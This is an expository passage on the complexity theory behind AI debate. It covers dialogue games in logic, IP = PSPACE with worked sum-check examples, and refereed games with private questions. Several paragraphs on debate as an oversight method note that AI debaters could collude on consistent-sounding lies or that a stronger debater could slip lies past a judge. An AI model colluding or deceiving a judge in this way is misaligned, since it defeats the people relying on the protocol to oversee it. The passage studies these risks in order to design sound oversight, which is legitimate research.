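Suppose that debates with k statements could settle whether a formula has at least N solutions. An algorithm could find the exact count by testing different values of N, and could then solve any problem in the hierarchy. A debate can reproduce this with one extra statement, in which Alice gives the algorithm's run, including the answers it received. The debaters then argue about those answers. The hierarchy would therefore collapse to level k + 1. If it doesn't collapse, no fixed number of statements is enough for exact counting.

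This argument doesn't cover primes, because nobody has shown that counting them is as hard as counting the solutions of a formula. Estimates are easier than exact counts. Stockmeyer showed in the 1980s how to approximate such counts with an oracle for Σ₂P, so a three-statement debate can distinguish a formula with at least 2N solutions from one with at most N.

### When the judge consults a black box

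Nobody has proved that extra rounds help in debates without an oracle. *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits* (Rossman, Servedio and Tan, 2015) proves that they do help when the judge and the debaters can all consult a random oracle, whose answer to each yes-or-no query is fixed in advance by a fair coin toss. A polynomial-time judge can make only polynomially many queries. With probability 1, the hierarchy relative to this oracle is infinite, so for every d, debates with d + 1 statements can settle a problem that debates with d statements can't.

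The proof treats a debate as a circuit whose inputs are the oracle's answers. Alice's choices become OR gates and Bob's become AND gates, matching the existential and universal configurations of an alternating machine. Each extra statement adds a layer. Rossman and colleagues constructed a function that a small circuit with d layers computes exactly. They proved that a circuit with one layer fewer must be enormous to do much better than guessing on random inputs. Håstad had proved in 1986 that such a circuit must be enormous to get every input right, which was enough to show that the hierarchy is infinite for some oracle. The newer, stronger result shows that it is infinite for almost all oracles.

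An older result shows that a growing number of rounds can settle questions that a fixed number cannot. Suppose the question is whether the oracle answers yes to an odd number of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit queries. Debaters can settle this by halving the set of queries n times. Each time, Alice states whether each half contains an odd number of yes answers, and Bob picks a half to dispute. In 1986 Cai proved that, for a random oracle, no fixed number of polynomially long statements is enough.

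If a theorist models human judgement as an oracle and assumes nothing else about it, these results rule out any proof that a fixed number of rounds always suffices. But people's judgements on related questions are connected, and that structure might make extra rounds unnecessary. At the extreme, an oracle that could solve every PSPACE problem would let a judge settle them all without any debate.

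The order of speaking can also matter for all but finitely many of a problem's yes-inputs. Istrate (2026), in *Separations with Immunity Relative to a Random Oracle in Computational Complexity*, proved that, relative to a random oracle, every level k has a problem in ΣₖP with infinitely many yes-inputs but no infinite subset of them in ΠₖP. If Bob opens instead of Alice, a k-statement debate on this problem that never gives a false yes can confirm only finitely many of the yes-inputs. The same is true with Σ and Π exchanged.

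None of this settles whether the hierarchy is infinite without an oracle. Rossman and colleagues cite a theorem by Book that if the hierarchy collapsed for a random oracle, it would also collapse without one, but a collapse without an oracle would not imply a collapse for a random one. Random oracles have misled theorists before. Istrate recounts a proof that, for a random oracle, some problems in Π₁P have no interactive proof (a protocol in which one untrusted prover convinces a randomised judge), although without the oracle every problem in PSPACE, which contains Π₁P, has one.

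## Games of assertion and challenge in logic

Logicians studied games much like debate before complexity theorists did. In 1958 the German philosopher Paul Lorenzen proposed explaining logic through a dialogue in which one player, the proponent, asserts a statement and the other, the opponent, attacks it. He developed the idea with Kuno Lorenz. To match the earlier examples, Alice is the proponent here and Bob is the opponent.

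### Attack and defence

In these dialogues, the meaning of a word such as "and" or "or" is a rule for arguing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* gives one form of attack and defence for each:

| Assertion | Attack | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| A ∧ B | Ask for A or ask for B | Assert the half asked for |
| A ∨ B | Ask for a half | Assert A or assert B |
| A ⇒ B | Assert A | Assert B |
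| ¬A | Assert A | None |
| ∀x A(x) | Name an object t | Assert A(t) |
| ∃x A(x) | Ask for an example | Name an object t and assert A(t) |

Someone who claims "A and B" must be able to defend both, so the attacker chooses which one to challenge. Someone who claims "A or B" needs to defend only one, so the defender chooses which.

The table applies equally to both players. Five further rules govern the course of the game, and some of them treat the players differently:

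1. Alice starts by asserting a statement that contains at least one logical word or symbol. The players then take turns to attack or defend.
2. Alice may assert an atomic statement, meaning one with no logical words in it, only if Bob has already asserted it.
3. A player who faces several unanswered attacks may answer only the latest.
4. A player may answer each attack at most once.
5. Bob may attack each of Alice's assertions at most once, but Alice may repeat her attacks.

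Alice wins if Bob has no legal move left. The second rule prevents her from bringing in any facts of her own, so the game tests only her reasoning.

For example, let a mean "the shop is open" and b mean "the lights are on". Alice asserts (¬a ∨ b) ⇒ (a ⇒ b), which says that if the shop is closed or the lights are on, then the lights are on if the shop is open. The dialogue goes like this:

1. Bob attacks by asserting ¬a ∨ b.
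2. Alice defends by asserting a ⇒ b.
3. Bob attacks that by asserting a.
4. Alice can't assert b yet, because Bob hasn't. Instead she attacks ¬a ∨ b, so Bob has to choose a half.
5. If Bob chooses b, Alice can now assert b as her defence. If he chooses ¬a, she attacks it by asserting a, which he has already asserted, and he has no defence.

Alice wins whichever half Bob chooses, so she has a winning strategy. Winning a single dialogue would prove less, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) illustrates with a ∧ (a ⇒ a). Bob can win by asking for the first half, which Alice may not assert, but he loses if he asks for the second. The prime-counting debate had the same weakness when Bob disputed the wrong half of the range.

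### Winning strategies as proofs

Alice has a winning strategy for a statement exactly when the statement is provable in intuitionistic logic. This logic is stricter than ordinary, or classical, logic and explains logical words in terms of proofs instead of truth and falsehood. Proving "A or B" requires a proof of A or a proof of B, so intuitionistic logic does not accept "A or not A" as a general law.

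The dialogue for a ∨ ¬a shows how the rules produce this result. Bob asks Alice to assert one half of the statement. Alice can't assert a before Bob does, so she asserts ¬a, and Bob attacks it by asserting a. Alice would now like to switch to a, but the rules don't allow her a second answer. If the rules let her answer any earlier attack as often as she liked, while still restricting Bob, she would have winning strategies for exactly the statements provable in classical logic. Irving and colleagues' holiday debate is similarly strict, because Alice loses if she switches from Alaska to Hawaii.

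Lorenz asserted that winning strategies match intuitionistic proofs, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walter Felscher gave the first correct and complete proof of this in 1985. Felscher described algorithms that turn any winning strategy into a formal proof and vice versa, which is possible because both are trees. *Completeness Theorems for First-Order Logic Analysed in Constructive Type Theory (Extended Version)* (2020) shows that in a proof system built around the dialogue rules, the premises of a proof step correspond to the replies open to the opponent. A program can therefore search for proofs by searching for winning strategies, as the theorem prover Kuno does in *Dialogues for proof search* (2014).

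Lorenzen claimed that his games justified both intuitionistic and classical logic. But small changes to the rules can produce either one, so the games can't show which is right without a separate reason for choosing the rules. *Toward a structure theory for Lorenzen dialogue games* (2013) notes that some of the rules appear arbitrary. Anyone who explains logic through games should also say what a player achieves by winning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* says that Lorenzen never gave a convincing answer. It adds that some of his "attacks", such as choosing which half of an "and" statement to discuss, look more like help. Hodges and Krabbe debated whether games can explain logic in *Dialogue Foundations* (2001), where Hodges argued that they give helpful metaphors for it but don't really explain it. These objections don't affect Felscher's theorem.

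### Hintikka's games and truth

The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka designed games to test whether a statement is true in a given model. A model is a collection of objects and the facts about them. The idea of explaining "every" and "some" by who chooses the object goes back at least to an 1898 lecture by Charles Sanders Peirce.

In Hintikka's game, Alice tries to show that a statement is true. She chooses one side of each "or" and an object for each "there is", and Bob does the same for each "and" and "for all". At "not", the players swap roles. When they reach an atomic statement, the winner depends on whether it is true in the model.

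In the game for the statement "for every number there is a larger one", Bob names a number and Alice tries to name a larger one. If the model contains all the whole numbers, Alice wins by adding one to Bob's number. If it contains only the numbers from 1 to 10, Bob wins by naming 10. Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the statement is true in the model.

Alice can always win with "a or not a" in Hintikka's game, because a is either true or false in the model and she can choose the correct half. In Lorenzen's game she has no facts to consult. If Alice has no winning strategy in Hintikka's game, the statement is false, whereas in Lorenzen's game it is only unprovable, and its negation may be unprovable too, as with a ⇒ b.

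The formula game behind the debate theorem is a Hintikka game in which 0 and 1 are the only objects and the judge evaluates the part in brackets.

As in the formula game, one player always has a winning strategy in Hintikka's game. But there may be no winning strategy if a player has to move without seeing what the other has done. In a two-move example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob secretly chooses 0 or 1 and Alice wins if she chooses the same number, so neither player has a strategy that is certain to win. Hintikka later helped to develop a logic based on games of this kind.

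### Statman's theorem

The exact link between Lorenzen's dialogues and PSPACE comes from propositional formulas, which have no "for all" or "there is". Statman (1979) proved in *Intuitionistic propositional logic is polynomial-space complete* that deciding whether such a formula is provable in intuitionistic logic is PSPACE-complete. For classical logic, the corresponding problem is in Π₁P, so Bob needs only one statement. He names values for the variables that make the formula false, and the judge checks them.

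To prove Statman's theorem, a reduction has to express quantifiers in a language that lacks them. Švejdar (2003), in *On the Polynomial-Space Completeness of Intuitionistic Propositional Logic*, gives a short proof that includes the following translation. Here A is the translation of the rest of the formula, and q is a new variable for each "there is":

- "For all x, A" becomes (x ∨ ¬x) ⇒ A.
- "There is x such that A" becomes (A ⇒ q) ⇒ ((x ⇒ q) ∨ (¬x ⇒ q)).

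Lorenzen's rules show why the translation works, although Švejdar's proof doesn't mention dialogues. In the first case, Bob attacks by asserting x ∨ ¬x. Alice asks him to assert one half, so he has to choose a value for x, and then she has to defend A.

In the second case, Bob attacks by asserting A ⇒ q. Alice defends by asserting the "or" statement. Bob asks her for a half, and she chooses x ⇒ q to make x true or ¬x ⇒ q to make it false. Bob attacks her choice by asserting x or ¬x, which records the value. Alice now needs q, but she may not assert it before Bob does, so she attacks A ⇒ q by asserting A. If Bob replies with q, she repeats it and wins. He therefore has to attack A instead, and the dialogue moves on to the rest of the formula.

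For example, ∃x ∀y (x ∨ y) is true because Alice can make x true. If she does, Bob has to assert x, which she can later use to defend x ∨ y whatever value he chooses for y. If she makes x false, Bob makes y false too, and she can't assert x or y. She can repeat her earlier attacks, but Bob can repeat his replies, so she never wins.

The translation depends on Alice being unable to change her choice. In classical logic, (x ⇒ q) ∨ (¬x ⇒ q) is true whatever x and q are, so every formula beginning with "there is" would be provable, even if it were false.

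A more obvious translation of "there is x such that A" would be (x ⇒ A) ∨ (¬x ⇒ A). But this contains two copies of A, so the formula's length could double with every quantifier, as it did in the first translation of the midpoint game. Using q in place of A means A only has to appear once.

The other half of the theorem is that polynomial memory is enough. Since dialogues can go on forever, a program can't follow each one to its end. *Proof search in multi-succedent sequent calculi for intuitionistic logic* (2013) gives an algorithm that searches for a proof one branch at a time, and shows that the number of steps in a branch is at most quadratic in the size of the formula. It also cites a method by Hudelmaier that needs only O(n log n) memory.

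*Between proof construction and SAT-solving* (2024) suggests using intuitionistic formulas as a common language for PSPACE problems. For example, a sequence of moves in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing crates around a warehouse, can correspond to the steps of constructing a proof.

If formulas may also contain quantifiers over objects, no program that always halts can decide whether Alice has a winning strategy, so the problem is outside R. It is still easy to check whether the players in a finished dialogue followed the rules.

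### Disputations and consistency

Rules for formal argument are much older than modern logic. In the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, logicians wrote treatises on a kind of disputation called *obligationes*. In the most common form, an opponent proposes a statement, typically a false one, and a respondent agrees to treat it as true. The opponent then proposes more statements, and the respondent has to concede, deny or doubt each one.

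Under the rules of the English logician Walter Burley, the respondent must concede whatever follows from the starting statement and the earlier answers, deny whatever contradicts them, and answer everything else according to the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* gives a modern example that starts from the false statement that Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania. The opponent proposes that Atlanta is south of the Mason–Dixon line, which forms Pennsylvania's southern border. The respondent concedes this because it is true, and must then concede that the capital of Pennsylvania is south of the line. If the opponent proposes the same two statements in the opposite order, the respondent must deny both.

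The respondent is consistent in both disputations, so consistency alone doesn't make the answers true. The disputations were not meant to establish facts, and historians still disagree about their purpose.

The philosopher Charles Hamblin revived the study of rules for dialogue, notably in his book *Fallacies* (1970). His dialogue systems regulate what each speaker may say and record what each is committed to. A game that Pavel Pudlák described in 2000 also depends on a record of earlier answers. It resembles a trial in which a lawyer questions a guilty defendant who is willing to lie. The lawyer can always force a contradiction eventually, but has limited space for recording the answers and may have to erase some. Logicians study how long proofs have to be by working out how much space the lawyer needs.

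### Similarities to AI debate

AI debate shares a basic idea with Lorenzen's and Hintikka's games, which is that the right answer is the one a player can defend against every possible challenge. As in those games, the players' choices act as the quantifiers "there is" and "for all". *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes its protocols in similar terms, except that the player defending a correct "yes" needs only a high enough probability of winning.

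Irving and colleagues also have a rule like the one for attacking an "and" statement, under which a debater who makes several arguments can lose if the opponent finds a flaw in just one. They contrast this with competitive debating, which penalises people for leaving any of their opponent's arguments unanswered. The rule keeps debates short, but it doesn't suit a case built from many pieces of weak evidence, which may still hold if one piece fails. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it.

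The logical games differ from AI debate mainly in how they are judged. In the games, explicit rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, so anyone who can follow the rules will reach the same verdict. A human judge in an AI debate has to interpret ordinary language and may misunderstand it. People also tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the judge in their theorem is "limited but free of error".

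A debate about the world depends on facts as well as logic, so it is closer to Hintikka's game than to Lorenzen's. In Lorenzen's game, Alice can win by reasoning correctly from something false that Bob has asserted, whereas in Hintikka's, a model determines whether each atomic statement is true. An AI debate has no such model, so the judge has to decide whether those statements are true.

Irving and colleagues don't cite Lorenzen, Lorenz, Hintikka or Hamblin, and they seem to have reached the idea independently. They write that they found debate while trying to understand amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person who answers questions with the help of copies of the model.

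*Elenchus* (2026) describes a system based on dialogues between a prover and a sceptic, and compares it with AI debate. A language model challenges a person's position, but the person decides what the position is and which inferences hold. The result is a structured record of what the person thinks follows from what, rather than a verdict on which side won.

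## One prover instead of two: IP = PSPACE

In a debate, Bob finds the weak point in Alice's claims and steers the dispute towards it. In an interactive proof, Alice alone tries to convince a polynomial-time judge who can toss coins. She has unlimited computing power and may be lying. IP is the class of problems that such proofs can settle, and Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that it equals PSPACE, the class that debate can settle. The judge's random questions can therefore replace Bob, although the judge first has to turn the problem into algebra.

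### Completeness, soundness and coin tosses

An interactive proof has to meet two conditions:

- Completeness: if the answer is yes, some prover can make the judge accept with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if the answer is no, no prover can make the judge accept with probability above 1/3.

The probabilities come from the judge's coin tosses. Their exact values don't matter, because the judge can make both kinds of error as rare as needed by repeating the protocol and taking the majority result.

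In *Computational Complexity* (2007), Arora and Barak give the example of a woman who says she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. A sceptic pours them into two unmarked cups in random order while her back is turned, and asks which is which. If she can't tell, she has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of passing 50 such tests. A similar protocol can show that two networks differ by more than the labels on their nodes. The judge secretly picks one network, shuffles its labels, shows Alice the result and asks which network it was. She can always answer correctly if the networks differ by more than their labels, but can only guess if they don't.

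If the judge tossed no coins, Alice could predict every question and give the judge the whole conversation in advance as a written proof, so the protocol could settle only problems in NP. Arora and Barak add that the judge also has to accept some risk of error, because a protocol in which no prover could ever get a false claim accepted would again settle only problems in NP. The judge in the formula game needs no coins and makes no errors under optimal play, because Bob's choices replace the random questions.

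### Turning a formula into a polynomial

Suppose Alice wants to prove how many of the four settings of x₁ and x₂ make "x₁ or x₂" true. The answer is 3. In a debate, she would state one count for x₁ = 0 and another for x₁ = 1, and Bob would dispute one of them. If the judge instead picked a half at random each time, he would almost certainly miss the false claim in a large formula, just as Bob would in the debate about primes if he chose at random.

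Arithmetisation solves this problem by replacing the formula with a polynomial. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The polynomial matches the formula when every variable is 0 or 1, but it also has values at other numbers, where the formula has no meaning.

The arithmetic is modulo a prime, so numbers wrap around. Modulo 101, for example, −23 and 78 are the same number. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. So if Alice states a false polynomial of low degree, it is wrong at almost every point, and checking it at a random point will probably expose the error.

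### Sum-check on "x₁ or x₂"

Katz's *ZK Proofs* gives the general form of the sum-check protocol, which verifies the sum of a polynomial over all settings of its variables. Here the polynomial is p(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, and Alice claims its four values add up to 3 modulo 101.

1. Alice leaves the first variable open and adds up over the second. She sends g₁(X) = p(X, 0) + p(X, 1) = X + 1.
2. The judge checks that g₁ has degree at most 1 and that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 1 + 2 = 3. The judge then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5. Since g₁(5) = 6, Alice now has to show that p(5, 0) + p(5, 1) = 6.
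3. Alice sends g₂(Y) = p(5, Y) = 5 − 4Y.
4. The judge checks the degree again and that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 5 + 1 = 6. The judge picks another random number, say 7, and computes g₂(7) = −23.
5. The judge puts both numbers into the original polynomial. Since p(5, 7) = 5 + 7 − 35 = −23, the judge accepts.

The values g₁(0) = 1 and g₁(1) = 2 are the counts Alice would have stated in a debate. The judge examines another point on the line through both values instead of choosing one of the two counts, because an error in either count will probably show up there.

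Now suppose Alice claims that the sum is 4. The honest line X + 1 would fail the first check, so she has to send a different one, such as 2X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 3. This line meets the honest one only at X = 0. If the judge picks 0, Alice is left with a true claim and can answer honestly from then on. If the judge picks 5, her line gives 11 but the true value is 6, so she has to defend another false claim. She might send Y + 5, which passes the next check because 5 + 6 = 11. But it agrees with the true line, 5 − 4Y, only at Y = 0. If the judge then picks 7, her line gives 12 but p(5, 7) is −23, so the judge rejects.

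Alice could choose other false lines, but each agrees with the true line at no more than one of the 101 points. She has two chances to get lucky, each with probability at most 1/101, so her lie succeeds with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. More computing power can't raise that limit. If the judge runs the protocol twice with fresh random numbers, the limit falls to about 1 in 2,550.

Alice must send each line before she sees the next random number. If she knew the judge would pick 5, she could send 57X + 24. Its values at 0 and 1 add to 105, which is 4 modulo 101. Its value at 5 is 309, which is 6 modulo 101, the true value. She could then be honest for the rest of the protocol and win.

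The judge also needs to check the degree, because otherwise Alice could send a polynomial of degree 100 that equals X + 1 everywhere except at 0, where it is 2 instead of 1. This polynomial would pass the check for a sum of 4, and the judge would catch her only by picking 0.

A formula with n variables takes n rounds. If the polynomial has degree at most d in each variable and the prime is q, the judge accepts a false claim with probability at most nd/q. The prime must also be larger than any possible count, because 3 and 104 are the same number modulo 101. With 100 variables, a degree of 1,000 and a prime above 2¹⁰⁰, the chance of error is below 1 in 10²⁵. The judge evaluates the original polynomial only once, while Alice's first message alone is a sum over 2⁹⁹ settings.

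### From counting to quantified formulas

Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, first used this technique on the permanent, a number computed from a square grid of numbers. If the grid records which of N boys and N girls are willing to dance together, its permanent is the number of ways to pair everyone up. The permanent of a large grid depends on those of smaller ones, so one claim turns into several. To merge two claims about grids C and D, the judge asks for the permanent of C + x(D − C) as a polynomial in x, which equals the permanent of C at x = 0 and that of D at x = 1. The judge then picks a random x, which leaves only one claim to check. For a 10 × 10 grid of 0s and 1s, the judge accepts a false claim at the end of the protocol with probability below 1 in 3,600.

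Computing permanents is as hard as counting the solutions of formulas, so by Toda's theorem every problem in the polynomial hierarchy has an interactive proof. Lund and colleagues say that theorists had generally believed IP was not much larger than NP. Shamir then extended Lund and colleagues' result to all of PSPACE. Mittmann's *IP = PSPACE* (2006) dates the first result to 13 December 1989 and Shamir's to 26 December.

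To reach PSPACE, the protocol has to handle the quantifiers "for all" and "there is". It handles "for all x" by multiplying the polynomial's values at x = 0 and x = 1, and "there is an x" by combining those values with the rule for "or". The complete expression equals 1 if the quantified formula is true and 0 if it is false. Alice and the judge can remove one quantifier at a time, much as they removed variables from the sum.

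However, each of these operations can double the degree in the remaining variables. For a formula with n quantifiers and m clauses (short "or" statements joined by "and"), the degree can reach 2ⁿ · 3m (Katz, *Notes on Complexity Theory*, 2011). Alice's messages could then be exponentially long, and the judge would not have time to read them.

Shamir kept the degree low by adding dummy variables to the formula. Alexander Shen later found a simpler method, degree reduction, which Katz uses. Since 0 and 1 equal all their positive powers, replacing x² or x⁵ with x doesn't change a polynomial's value when x is 0 or 1. For example, "for all y, x" becomes x · x = x², which reduces to x.

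x² and x differ at numbers other than 0 and 1, so the judge has to check each reduction. Suppose Alice claims that the reduced polynomial has the value 5 at x = 5. She sends the unreduced polynomial, g(X) = X². The judge draws the straight line through its values at 0 and 1, checks that the line has the value 5 at x = 5, and picks a new random number, say 7. Alice must then defend the claim that the unreduced polynomial is 49 at x = 7. A false polynomial of degree 2 can agree with the true one at no more than two points, so modulo 101 this step adds at most 2/101 to the chance of error.

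The protocol repeats this reduction for all the variables still open at each quantifier, so the number of steps grows as the square of the number of variables. By Katz's formulas, a formula with 100 variables needs 5,150 steps. If it has 400 clauses and the protocol uses a 64-bit prime, the chance that the verifier accepts the formula when it is false is below 1 in 10¹³. In a debate about the same formula, the two debaters would state 100 bits in total.

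The proof of the converse, that every problem in IP is in PSPACE, uses almost the same depth-first search as for debate. Where the debate search looks for Bob's best reply, this one averages over the judge's possible random messages. The result is the highest probability with which any prover could make the judge accept.

Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, in *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, therefore describe IP = PSPACE as a result about debates in which one player moves at random. A random Bob would be a very weak opponent in the original formula game, where one wrong bit can lose the game. Arithmetisation changes the game so that nearly all of his moves are good.

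### Comparing the two protocols

Because the classes are equal, every problem in PSPACE has a suitable judge for each protocol. But the same judge may not work in both, and the judge may have different reasons for relying on the result in each.

| | Debate | Interactive proof |
|---|---|---|
| Provers | Two, with opposite aims | One |
| Judge | Can be deterministic | Has to toss coins |
| How the dispute narrows | Bob picks a half or a bit | The judge picks a random point on a polynomial |
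| Chance of accepting a false claim | None under optimal play | Small, whatever the prover does |
| Power needed for the right answer to win | Its defender can find winning moves | The prover can compute the polynomials |
| Equality | The debaters are about equally strong | Not needed |
| Collusion | The debaters must not cooperate | No second prover to collude with |
| Final check | At ordinary inputs, such as 0s and 1s | At arbitrary numbers |

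The main advantage of the interactive proof is that its soundness holds against every possible prover. A judge who accepts therefore has strong evidence for the claim without knowing anything about Alice's abilities or motives. A debate's verdict, by contrast, is reliable only if the loser played well. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, makes a related distinction between a method whose answers are correct under optimal play and one whose answers a person could verify.

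Debaters therefore have to be about equally strong. Irving and colleagues warn that if Alice is too strong, she may be able to lie in ways Bob can't refute, and they suggest using the same model for both sides. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that it may be unrealistic to assume that the two models are equally able and that one is truthful. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, describe the second assumption as having one of the powerful models on the judge's side. The 2018 theorem requires Bob to want to win and to know how, but it doesn't require a debater who values honesty, since Bob exposes a lie in order to win.

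If Bob wants to help Alice, he can let a lie through by disputing only her true statements. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but pointed out that without an independent definition of honesty, the two could collude on lies that sound consistent. A judge with a single prover does not face this risk of collusion.

But an interactive proof can end without an answer. If the judge rejects, Alice may have lied or been unable to do the calculations. A sufficiently powerful Alice could prove either a yes or a no, because the negation of every PSPACE question is also in PSPACE, but a weaker one might prove neither. A debate always has a winner, even when both debaters are too weak for the verdict to mean much.

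Interactive proofs can also require far more work from an honest prover. Suppose Alice claims that no setting of the variables makes a formula true. In a debate, Bob has one statement in which to name a setting that does, and if there isn't one, Alice wins without doing anything. In the interactive proof, she has to show that the number of such settings is zero, which involves adding up values over all possible settings. Lund and colleagues asked whether a prover could prove such claims if it could find out only whether formulas have solutions, and not how many. They also noted that if a fixed number of rounds were enough to prove all such claims interactively, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

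The last difference is how much the judge has to know about the computation. In the worked example, the judge had to evaluate "x₁ or x₂" at 5 and 7, which was easy because the judge had the formula. A judge who knew only the formula's four truth values could still have calculated the answer by giving the three true settings weights of −28, −30 and 35, which add up to −23. But with 100 variables, this method would require up to 2¹⁰⁰ truth values. The judge in a debate needs only one of them, so a black box that answers a single ordinary question is enough.

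A person is this kind of black box. They can judge whether a passage in a contract is fair, but they have no answer for a passage whose bits are 5 and 7 instead of 0 and 1. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* cites the single-prover protocol's need for a mathematically precise task as the reason to use competing provers. IP = PSPACE can fail when the parties consult an oracle, and the single-prover protocols of Chen and colleagues and Guan and colleagues avoid this problem only under extra conditions.

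A designer can therefore turn a debate about Go into an interactive proof, but cannot in general do the same for a debate with a human judge.

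## Competing provers with private information

Debates, which have two competing provers, and interactive proofs, which have a judge who tosses coins, can each decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. A refereed game has both features and also lets the judge question each prover in private. With one private exchange, refereed games can decide every problem in PSPACE, whereas open debates with a fixed number of statements can decide only the problems in one level of the polynomial hierarchy. With polynomially many exchanges, refereed games can decide every problem in EXP.

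### Two lawyers and a judge

In *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* (1984), John Reif studied how secrecy affects the time needed to decide whether a player has a strategy that is certain to win. If each position fits in polynomial memory and both players see all of it, a program can decide this in exponential time, as in chess on an n × n board. Reif showed that the time can become doubly exponential if the players can hide parts of the position from each other.

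*The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1990) describes a court where two lawyers know every detail of a case and the judge has little time to learn it. One lawyer wants the judge to get the facts right and the other doesn't, but the judge can't tell which is which. If the lawyers hear everything, the judge can settle any PSPACE problem by having them play a game such as the formula game. This also works with many lawyers, provided at least one is truthful. The judge picks two who disagree, lets them play, dismisses the loser and repeats.

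Feige and colleagues proved that secret coin tosses don't let this judge decide any problem outside PSPACE if a lying lawyer always hears the honest one's message before replying. The proof uses another depth-first search. At the end of each possible conversation, the program counts the sequences of coin tosses that would have led the judge to ask those questions and then decide "yes". Working backwards, it takes the larger count when Alice speaks and the smaller when Bob speaks, and adds the counts when the judge speaks.

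The assumption about who hears whom is essential. If the honest lawyer always heard the liar first, the judge could ask each for one bit and decide "yes" if the bits differ and "no" if they match. The honest lawyer could then always produce the right verdict, even on a question that no program can answer. Feige and colleagues left it as a "major open question" whether a judge could decide questions outside PSPACE if neither lawyer heard the other.

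### Why the players have to randomise

A small version of the debate about primes shows how privacy changes the game. Alice again claims that there are 19 primes up to 64, when there are 18. The judge privately asks her how many are in each half of the range, and privately asks Bob which half to dispute. Alice must add the extra prime to one half. The judge counts the primes in the half Bob names. The judge also tosses a secret coin and, if it lands heads, counts the lower half too. The table gives the probability that the judge catches Alice.

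| | Bob disputes the lower half | Bob disputes the upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Extra prime in the lower half | 1 | 1/2 |
| Extra prime in the upper half | 0 | 1 |

In an open debate, Bob would see Alice's counts and always catch her. Here he has to guess which half to dispute. If he always disputes the lower half, Alice can put the extra prime in the upper half and never get caught. If he always disputes the upper half, she can put it in the lower half and escape half the time.

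Bob does better by disputing the lower half with probability 1/3 and the upper half with probability 2/3. The judge then catches Alice with probability 2/3 wherever she puts the extra prime. Alice can keep that probability from going any higher by putting the prime in the lower half with probability 2/3, whereas the judge would catch her every time if Bob could predict her choice.

A plan like this, which chooses at random between deterministic strategies, is called a mixed strategy. The probability that each player can guarantee, here 2/3, is the value of the game. A good mixed strategy works even against an opponent who knows its probabilities, but not against one who knows the outcome of the random choice. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, calls mixed strategies essential to the theory and says earlier attempts to do without them were unsatisfactory.

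A refereed game settles a problem if Alice, who argues for yes, can win with probability at least 2/3 however Bob plays whenever the answer is yes, and Bob can hold her probability of winning to at most 1/3 however she plays whenever the answer is no.

### PSPACE in a single exchange

Feige and Kilian proved in "Making Games Short" (1997) that refereed games with one exchange can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. In these games, the judge sends each debater a question before seeing either answer, then reaches a verdict from the two answers.

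The sum-check protocol needs several rounds because Alice must commit to each polynomial before she learns the next random number. With two debaters, the judge can ask everything at once and keep different numbers secret from each. Take the earlier example, where p(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ and the arithmetic is modulo 101. Alice claims that the four values add up to 4, and Bob says 3, which is correct. The judge secretly picks 5 and 7, and the game goes like this:

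1. The judge asks Alice for the line g₁(X) = p(X, 0) + p(X, 1), without telling her either number.
2. At the same time, the judge tells Bob the number 5 and asks him for the line g₂(Y) = p(5, Y). He replies with 5 − 4Y.
3. The judge checks Bob's line at 7. It gives −23, which matches p(5, 7).
4. The judge adds the values of Bob's line at 0 and 1, which gives 5 + 1 = 6. Alice's line should therefore equal 6 at X = 5.
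5. Alice's line has to support her claim of 4, so she might have sent 2X + 1. It gives 11 at X = 5, and she loses.

If Alice were honest and Bob were lying, Bob would need a false line to make hers look wrong. But he doesn't know that the judge will check his line at 7, so he would probably fail the third step. A false line from either debater has at most a 1 in 101 chance of passing its check. Alice could improve her chances if Bob told her the number 5, but he has no reason to help his opponent.

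A third variable causes a problem because the judge has to ask either Alice or Bob about p(5, 7, Z). Asking Alice would reveal the number 5, which has to stay secret from her, and asking Bob would reveal the number 7, which has to stay secret from him.

Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, build on Feige and Kilian's work and give a protocol that hides the point the judge wants to check by placing it on a curve. The judge draws a random curve through the point and asks one debater for a single polynomial that gives the values along the curve. Only the judge knows which point matters. The judge gives the other debater either the point itself or a line through it, then compares the two debaters' answers at that point.

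The judge starts with a value it can compute without help and works back towards the disputed claim. As long as all the polynomials checked so far are true, the judge knows what value the next one should have at the secret point. The first false polynomial will almost certainly have a different value there, and the judge rules against whoever sent it.

For the converse, a program with polynomial memory has to estimate the value of the game. It can't store a whole strategy, which is a table with an answer for every possible question, because there are 2¹⁰⁰ questions of 100 bits. According to *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (Gutoski, 2010), Feige and Kilian's program guesses the table's entries and reads each one only once.

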